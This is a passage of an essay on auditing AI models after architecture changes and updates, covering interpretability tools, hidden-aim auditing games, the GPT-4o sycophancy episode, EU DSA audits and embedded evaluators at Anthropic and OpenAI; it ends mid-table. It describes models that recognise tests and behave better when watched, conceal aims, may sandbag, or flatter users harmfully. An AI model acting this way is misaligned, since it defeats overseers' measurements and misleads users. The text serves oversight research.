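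These figures assume that every run is independent, but ten runs of the same scenario give the auditor less information than one run each of ten scenarios. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of runs needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is how strongly their results correlate. With 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,140 runs become about 3,200. The correlation can be high. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, for example, one small change to the instructions stopped nearly all the attacks. So writing more scenarios is usually better than repeating the same few.

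### Separating the architecture from everything else

A before-and-after comparison shows what the whole package of changes did. To find out what the loop did, the auditor needs a matched control, which is a model the developer trains on the same data, in the same order and with the same methods, but without the loop.

Two models trained with the same recipe but different random starting values can behave differently, so comparing one model of each design isn't enough. For this reason, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained each of their designs three times. On one of their tests, the results still varied so much between repeats that they didn't use it to compare designs. An auditor who saw only one looped and one unlooped model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the loop.

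A single control also can't settle the dispute about Astra. Korbak attributed its drop in monitorability to greater intelligence and not to architecture, but a loop might reduce monitorability *by* making the model more intelligent. The auditor could separate the two explanations with a second control, an ordinary model that the developer trains for longer until it is as capable as the looped one. Suppose a monitor catches the following shares of planted misbehaviour (all figures are invented):

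| Model | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the same training | 90% |
| Ordinary model trained longer, as capable as the looped one | 82% |
| Looped model | 80% |

Adding the loop lowered monitorability by 10 points. Eight of those points came from the extra capability and would have been lost however the developer achieved it, while only two are specific to the loop. The loop therefore did make the model harder to monitor, mainly by making it more capable. The auditor could split changes in OpenAI's two proxies, capability without a chain of thought and control over the chain of thought, in the same way.

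Nobody will train a second Astra to satisfy an auditor. But developers normally test a new design on small models before they commit to it, so they may already have suitable pairs. The auditor could ask for pairs of several sizes and see whether the gap grows with model size. If it is one point at 1 billion parameters, two at 8 billion and four at 60 billion, the auditor should expect more than four at the frontier, although the trend may not continue.

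The auditor also needs to know that the developer trained the control the way it says it did. Training logs are the obvious evidence. Cryptographic proofs might eventually help, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the proofs took up to about 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so they could only be used for spot checks.

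Without any control, the auditor can still report that the new version is harder to monitor than the old one, which is what most users need to know, but can't tell whether the loop caused the difference. If the developer trained the model to work with different numbers of passes, the auditor can partly make up for the missing control by running the same weights with one, two and three passes and checking whether monitorability falls with each added pass. If the developer trained the model only for three passes, running it with one may break it.

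### Looking inside both versions

Model diffing compares what happens inside two models, so it can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for.

A common tool for this is the crosscoder. Researchers run the same texts through both models and record the models' activations. They then train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared list of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as flattery. Each feature has a strength in each model. If a feature has a strength of 9 in the new model and 1 in the old one, the new model's share is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the new model. The researchers read the texts in which the feature is active, then turn it up or down and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

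Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. Because crosscoders tend to find what models share, they reserved part of the crosscoder's feature list for features that only one model has. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model from China, the method found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, without being told to look for politics. In a test on artificial data with known answers, the new method found more of the real differences but also raised more false alarms. They think this is a good tradeoff for safety work, and I agree, provided the auditor has time to check the alarms.

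In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of features. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy do this accurately. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

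This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the audit tests matter more than the reconstruction scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from the auditing game in which a model secretly aims to please reward models. An AI investigator with the new tool discovered the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Investigators with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

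That is a real improvement, but it means that the tool still missed the aim at least 85% of the time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the tool would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 17.5%.

The auditor has learned very little from the clean result. A positive result is much more useful because the auditor can check it in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

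The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for general themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at several tokens. They found that the rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it increased in tests on other models. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by briefly rewarding true statements at the end of training. They also found that longer training made the tool worse at some audit tasks while its reconstruction score kept improving, so an auditor shouldn't rely on that score to choose a version.

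Other researchers, cited by Bazzani and Mossing, found that several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. If that holds more widely, the tools can help explain a change the auditor has already seen, but they can't replace running both versions.

### Whether the tools survive a new architecture

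The tools carry over best when the change is small. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took description tools that Anthropic had trained for four open-weight models and applied them to lightly retrained versions. They subtracted the old model's activations from the new model's and used the tool to describe the difference. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the description contained the word. The tool detected harmful training better than questioning the model from outside did, but worse than the best existing model-diffing methods.

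Subtraction works because both models use the same positions in an activation for roughly the same purposes. If the 500th number helps to represent anger in the old model, it probably does in a lightly retrained version too. When a developer trains a new architecture from scratch, the 500th number could represent anything, so the difference between the old and new activations would be meaningless. The activations may also have different lengths.

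A crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns a separate translation for each model. But Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it only on ordinary transformers with 8 to 20 billion parameters. With a looped model, the auditor has to decide which pass to record. Layer 30 might run three times, and its activations after the first pass could mean something different from those after the third. An auditor who compares only the last pass with the old model could miss reasoning in the first two, which is the reasoning that auditors of looped models worry about most.

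The description tool has the same difficulty, since it reads one layer at a time and the choice of layer matters even in an ordinary model. In the auditing game, descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, while descriptions of an earlier layer did. An auditor of a looped model would probably have to train a new tool for each pass, which takes a lot of compute. For an ordinary model of 27 billion parameters, one stage of the training took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs.

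Before trusting a clean result, the auditor could test the tools on a known difference. The developer would train a harmless secret, such as a preference for the number 37, into copies of both models, and the auditor would check whether the tools find it in each. If they find it only in the old architecture, the auditor can't rely on a clean result for the new one. Tools that find the planted secret could still miss a dangerous one that nobody planted, but the test takes little effort and can show that a tool has stopped working.

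### Results that mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to Anthropic, the description tool found signs of recognition in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding test, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

Test recognition can reverse the result of a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose both versions behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The old version recognises 10% of the tests and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%. The new version recognises 60% and misbehaves in 6% of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 6% = 2.4%. The company would report that misbehaviour had fallen by a third, even though it had risen by half in real use, from 4% to 6%.

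An auditor can look for this by rewriting the tests to resemble real requests and running both versions of the model again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 tests, the rewritten tests never produced more signs of recognition than the originals. The researchers also suppressed recognition directly by altering the model's activations. If the new model's behaviour gets much worse under either method and the old model's doesn't, the original comparison was unfair to the old model.

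The signs are only a rough measure. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each run and counted the run as showing recognition if any description mentioned a test. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method found recognition less often than the chain of thought stated it, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a very long answer. The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how often the model recognised a test.

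Weak elicitation causes the opposite mistake. The tester fails to get the model's best performance, so a dangerous ability looks smaller than it is. For example, Bazzani and Mossing used 32 different wordings to ask an 8-billion-parameter model to work out facts about the author of a text, such as the author's native language. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so it had information that it didn't use when asked directly.

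To detect weak elicitation, the auditor should keep increasing the effort, with more attempts, better tools and a little extra training on similar tasks. If the score rises from 40% to 55% and then to 68% as the effort doubles each time, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. If the score goes from 66% to 68% and then stays there, the test probably has, unless the model is underperforming on purpose. Both versions should get the same amount of effort, but not necessarily the same prompts, because prompts that engineers have refined for the old version over months give it an unfair advantage.

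The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. This usually favours the new version, because its training data are more recent and more likely to include published tests. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes mentioned SWE-bench by name, which shows that the model could identify the test but not that it had memorised the answers. The same problem can affect an AI auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the auditing game. A model trained on that paper could have recalled the secret aim instead of finding it through the audit.

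The auditor can check whether a model was trained on the published test questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the old version scores 70% on the published questions and 68% on the new ones, while the new version scores 85% and 70%, the real improvement is about 2 points, not 15. With access to the training data, the auditor can also search for the questions directly, though a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases.

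### A specimen finding

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would also let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A finding about an invented model might read as follows.

> Our tests contradict the company's claim that Model B, which loops through 40 of its 80 layers three times, breaks security restrictions no more often than Model A, which it replaces. On 3 November, the hashes of Model B's weights, settings and filters matched those on the production servers, and we found no statistical difference between 250 answers from our copy and 250 from the public service. We then ran each model once on the same 1,140 scenarios, which we wrote ourselves. Model A broke restrictions in 23 and Model B in 46, a rise of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval: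 0.6 to 3.4). We have high confidence that Model B breaks restrictions more often in scenarios like these, but we don't know whether the loop is the reason. In three pairs of small models that the company had trained alike except for the loop, the looped ones broke restrictions 0.4 points more often (95% interval: −0.7 to 1.5). Model B showed signs of recognising the test in 22% of runs and Model A in 9%, so the difference in real use may be larger, but we consider this comparison weak because we used a separate tool for each model. This was an AAL-2 audit, and we relied on the company's records to identify the files its servers use. The finding expires after six months, or sooner if the company changes the weights or filters, runs the loop more than three times, gives the model new tools, or edits the security part of the system prompt. It does not cover models that only employees use. The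 company should withdraw the claim, and it should repeat the comparison with larger matched pairs before it increases the number of passes through the loop.

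## Auditing systemic risks after a changed model is released

The specimen audit compared two models on 1,140 scenarios. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, people start more conversations with it than that every second, even if each of them uses it only once a week. A change too small to show up in the laboratory can therefore affect a lot of people. Suppose an update raises the share of users who receive a harmful reply in a given week by 0.01 percentage points. That is

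1.2 billion × 0.0001 = 120,000 more people every week.

In a laboratory test with 10,000 conversations, an equal rise would add one harmful reply on average, and nobody would notice.

A flawed update also makes the same mistake more likely for every user at once. Human advisers make different mistakes, so a client who gets bad advice from one may get better advice from another. Asking a second chatbot may not help, because many products run on the same few models, and customers often don't know which model a product uses.

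### Which risks show before release

In EU law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to society from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four named systemic risks and to look for others.

| Systemic risk | What tests before release can show | What shows only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | What the model knows, how much it helps volunteers with harmless substitute tasks, how well the filters hold | Whether people with real intent try, and how they get past the filters |
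| Cyber offence | Success in simulated attacks | How many attackers adopt the model, and whether defenders gain as much from it |
| Loss of control | Whether the model evades oversight in staged situations | Its conduct over long tasks with real permissions, alongside many other agents |
| Harmful manipulation | How far one conversation shifts a volunteer's opinion | Effects of months of conversation, and of millions of people hearing the same thing |

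Auditors have to rely almost entirely on tests before release to assess weapons risks, because waiting for evidence from use could mean waiting for an attack. Loss of control can cause damage even before release, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Usage data matter most for manipulation, because a one-hour experiment with a volunteer can't show the effects of a year of daily conversations.

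Some harms don't fit well into any of the four. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions isn't necessarily manipulating anyone on somebody's behalf. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online platforms, covers this case more clearly. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists negative effects on "users' physical and mental well-being" among the risks.

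### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter its users. This is the best-documented case of a routine update going wrong at this scale. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

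A small change in the weighting can push a model towards flattery. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.) If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

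The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

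The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn.

Users noticed the change within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered their complaints, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him. Some replies were a more serious problem than an annoying tone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger" to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

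OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a great many people used the flawed version for several days even though OpenAI withdrew it quickly.

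The developer withdrew the update quickly because the flattery was blatant. If the update had instead made the model slightly more likely to approve of someone stopping their medication, users would have had little chance of noticing, because each sees only their own conversations.

An auditor with usage data could have looked for problems that the ratings didn't show. In conversations from both groups in the A/B test where the user described a plan or a belief, the auditor could have counted how often each version endorsed it. The auditor could have separately counted endorsements of plans that a doctor or a financial adviser would call dangerous, and checked whether the new version received its extra thumbs-up mainly because it agreed with people.

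The withdrawal made a second measurement possible. If the rate of endorsement rose with the rollout, dropped after Sunday night's prompt edit and dropped again as the old version returned, the update would almost certainly be the cause, because few outside events start and stop on the same dates. The size of the first drop would also show how much of the problem a prompt edit could fix. None of these data would show whether anyone acted on the replies, since someone who stopped taking medication might never mention it to the chatbot again.

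OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery, promising to let testers' doubts block a launch, and planning an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try some updates early. Volunteers can help OpenAI spot problems, but they are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than most users, so it still needs a randomly chosen group to measure how common a problem will be.

### Measuring a change in use

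Signatories of the EU Code commit to monitoring their models after release, as well as reporting serious incidents, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. An auditor could build on that monitoring with four kinds of evidence.

| Method | Data it needs | Who holds them | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with a comparison group | Which users had which version and when, and a measure of harm for each group | The developer | Harm to people who don't use the product |
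| Privacy-protected samples of conversations | Text of conversations, with version and date | The developer for its own app; often only the customer for products built on the model | What users do afterwards |
| Incident records | Reports of harm, with the version involved | The developer, its customers, hospitals, police | Harm that nobody connects with a model |
| Outside reports | Complaints, press investigations, academic studies | Users, journalists, researchers | How common the problem is |

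In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small random share of users and keeps the rest on the old one for a while. Suppose 0.05% of users receive a harmful reply in a normal week and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 0.06%, the same rise of 0.01 percentage points as in the earlier example. The auditor would need about 860,000 users in each group, according to the formula for comparing two versions in the laboratory. A laboratory test of that size would be very expensive, but a developer with 1.2 billion users could detect the rise after giving the update to only 1% of them, or 12 million people.

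This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful reply and never raises a false alarm. In practice, another AI system would have to read the conversations. If that system also wrongly flags 0.1% of users in each group, the auditor needs about 2.4 million users per group, which is still feasible. A bigger problem arises if the new model's style changes the rate of false alarms. For example, the system might flag a warmer model more often even if that model does no more harm. People therefore have to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from both versions.

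The comparison should run for longer than a normal product test. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on users' immediate reactions and too little on how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. If an update makes people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a week may be too short to see it, so the developer could keep a small group of users on the old version for a few months. It shouldn't do this when the update fixes a dangerous flaw in a safeguard, because the comparison group would still have the flaw.

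An auditor also can't learn much about harm to third parties from a comparison group. If someone uses the new version to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may all be using the old version or no chatbot. Political persuasion is hard to measure for a similar reason, because people who have the new version talk to people who don't. Releasing the update in some countries before others would help the auditor measure persuasion, but the result would be much less certain because countries differ in so many ways.

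Conversation samples raise the hardest privacy questions, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. The auditor can learn a lot without reading them. Software inside the company could sort the conversations into categories and give the auditor only the totals, leaving out any category with very few people. It could also change each total at random by a few dozen, which would make it hard to tell whether any particular person is included but would hardly affect a figure like 120,000. For checks that people have to do, a few members of the audit team could read conversations on the company's premises after software has removed names and other identifying details.

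Incident records are only useful if they show which version of the model was involved. Reports tend to rise when a product gains users or the press covers a problem, even if the model hasn't changed. During a staged release, the auditor can partly correct for this by comparing reports per million users between the old and new versions, since users of both see the same news coverage.

Outside reports can alert an auditor to a problem that nobody thought to measure, as they did with GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. For the other three methods, the auditor depends heavily on the developer, because outsiders usually can't tell which users had which version.

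### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Companies and their auditors have already tried to audit systemic risk in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the act, and each company chooses its own auditor.

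Companies published the first audit reports, covering 19 services, in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, most opinions were positive or positive with comments. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, the auditors declined to give a conclusion because the European Commission was investigating those platforms and, they said, might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also worried about liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

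Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip these subjects. EY can't easily blame a lack of access either, since it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests.

X was the only platform to receive negative opinions on systemic risk in that round. FTI Consulting, a smaller firm, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced the firm with BDO, which followed its industry group's advice to withhold conclusions during investigations. The act does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors regularly, but the change meant that X no longer had to answer to its most critical auditor.

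The second round of audits had similar results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, including some that KPMG audited. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, 32% of opinions were positive, 45% positive with comments, and 5% negative; in the other 18%, auditors reached no conclusion. On the duty to keep the supporting documents, 87% were positive. Auditors were evidently much more comfortable checking whether a company had kept the documents than whether it had understood its risks.

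By 1 December 2026, many companies had published a third set of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors still declined to judge areas under investigation. Deloitte, for instance, excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. FTI was again more critical. For the second year in a row, it rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors. It also found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. AliExpress's first auditor was KPMG, so a company that changes auditors doesn't always get a more lenient one.

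### Faults that would recur with AI models

Refusing to judge matters under investigation would be at least as damaging for AI models. A regulator will probably open an investigation after a serious incident, which is when the public will most want an independent opinion. An auditor's contract could state that an open investigation is not a reason to withhold a conclusion. The auditor could still note what evidence was missing.

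AI auditors would also lack clear criteria. Holznagel found that EY mostly copied its criteria for auditing Facebook from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract ruled out giving opinions on how to interpret the law. As a result, the audit mostly measured Facebook against the company's own reading of its duties. An AI developer could similarly define a "harmful reply" so narrowly that flattering someone with an eating disorder would not count.

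OpenAI's release process included standard tests, expert testers and an A/B test, and the company says it carried out all of them for the GPT-4o update. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a process and followed it would have missed the problem with the update, and could honestly have given a positive opinion. CERRE similarly complains that the DSA reports on terrorist content are compliance documents and that "overall they do not tell us much".

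The auditors' caution about algorithms would be an even bigger problem in AI audits. EY's audit of YouTube gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". That excluded the recommendation system, the source of many of YouTube's risks, but EY could still check how YouTube handled complaints and advertising. In a chatbot, the model produces nearly everything the user sees, so an audit with the same exclusion would have very little left to examine.

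A yearly audit is also too slow. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first DSA auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods assume that a procedure will keep working unless someone deliberately changes it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so an annual audit of one version could have been out of date within months.

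Solarova and colleagues also warn against trusting a system's explanations of its own behavior. They cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who asked a chatbot why it gave a certain answer could be misled in the same way.

Their remedy is to simulate users and record how the system responds. This should be easier with a chatbot than with a social network, because the auditor can send the chatbot the same message thousands of times. But a simulated user is a poor substitute for a lonely person who has talked to the chatbot every night for six months, and the model may detect the test. Simulations would therefore work best alongside real usage data.

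On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The additional duties apply from January 2027 and include a yearly outside audit. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The designation is based on the search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

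The designation also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risk. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service, which won't help much when most conversations are private.

The European Commission opened an evaluation of the whole DSA on 4 December and aims to finish it by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The evaluation would be a good opportunity to tell auditors what they must judge, especially when a service changes between audits. The DSA already requires a new risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. In the first round of audits, at least three auditors advised companies to write clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but did not say which launches had needed one. Under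 a policy it wrote itself, OpenAI would probably have launched the GPT-4o update without a new assessment, because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

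## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A yearly audit misses most changes to a model that its developer updates every few months. An evaluator who works inside the company could follow such changes while engineers are still making them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators do this. The agreements their companies reached over the next two months differ greatly in what the evaluators may see and say.

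### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise on 12 September, in an essay that urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes Altman's promise as expanding access for third-party evaluators. thezvi and Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, describe it as a promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access, which is much more demanding, since almost any new agreement expands access.

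In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control in the negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A few days later, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Another source said such talks get stuck because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A new architecture is a clear example of such information.

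### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

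The agreement is the top level of a three-tier system.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | A narrow review of one subject | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can dispute them in public |
| Third | METR | Close to that of an employee who assesses risks | Similar to the second tier |

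SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It described its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's AI business, as early-stage.

Anthropic also set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence. They need access to the models and to information about how the company trained them and how the safeguards work. They must also be free to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the last condition.

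Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose its examiners or turn them away.

### Whether METR can see the architecture

Press accounts of the announcement disagree on whether METR has no access to Anthropic's architecture or has access but may have to leave some details out of its reports. METR needs that access to properly audit an architecture change at Anthropic, but it can do the audit even if it has to omit those details.

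The longer Reuters story, carried by CNA, describes model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information as "off limits". Infobae, which quotes Anthropic's announcement in Spanish, lists the same three categories as exceptions to what employees may share with METR. A shorter Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions architecture only to say that "certain" details may be redacted. According to UA.News, TechCrunch also reported that Anthropic may remove architecture information from a report.

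These accounts are compatible if Anthropic uses the same list for both purposes. A company that never intended to share its architecture would still want the right to redact it, because six people with internal tools might come across a relevant file or work out part of the design. This seems the most likely explanation, and it would mean that METR can't ask to see how the layers are connected. But it is an inference from news reports, and only the exact wording of Anthropic's terms can show whether it is correct.

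Suppose Anthropic replaced an ordinary model with the hypothetical one described earlier, which runs 40 of its 80 layers three times. If the architecture is closed, METR could still test the new model and publish the results, which might show that it solves harder problems without writing a chain of thought. However, METR couldn't calculate the model's serial depth or tell whether the improvement came from the loop, better training data or a larger model. It also couldn't set a maximum depth as a validity condition, because it wouldn't know when Anthropic exceeded it.

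If Anthropic can only redact architecture details from the report, METR could still read the settings, count 160 layers and trace some runs. Anthropic could then remove the layer count, but METR could tell readers that it had checked the depth, that Anthropic had removed the figure, and that it thought the removal was unnecessary. It might also be able to publish a limit, such as "less than twice the depth of the previous model", if Anthropic did not count that as an architecture detail.

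If the model's code is closed to METR, Anthropic's engineers could run Google DeepMind's depth calculator on it while METR watches, and show METR only the result. This check would be weaker than reading the code, because METR would have to trust that the engineers had used the right code, but it would be much better than nothing.

### An earlier study and its redactions

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study gives some idea of how a large redaction works in practice. It began before the embedding agreement and is separate from it. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

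METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

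METR also saw figures showing how Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency had changed over time. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a company needs less computing to reach the same performance. If Anthropic had adopted a new architecture that saves computing, METR could have seen the improvement in these figures without learning what caused it.

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version still includes the main benchmark result, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR also says there that it is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence but, as Infobae reports, it acknowledged that the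 public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would increase the risks METR is worried about. This serious argument applies to architecture at least as strongly as to anything else Anthropic removed. If a loop makes models cheaper, publishing how it works would encourage other companies to build looped models.

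Even so, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. In a separate review of the company's August risk report, it compared the published version with a private one and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, but readers still learned the direction of the error. An auditor could similarly report that a system card plays down an architecture change.

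The embedding agreement gives Anthropic a much narrower right to redact than it had in this study, so METR's future reports should contain more evidence. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR also published a review of the risk report's misalignment section. METR had been reviewing such reports for about a year, so neither review is a good test of what the embedded team can do.

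### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each has a different task.

| Assessor | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, records of how OpenAI intervened in training |
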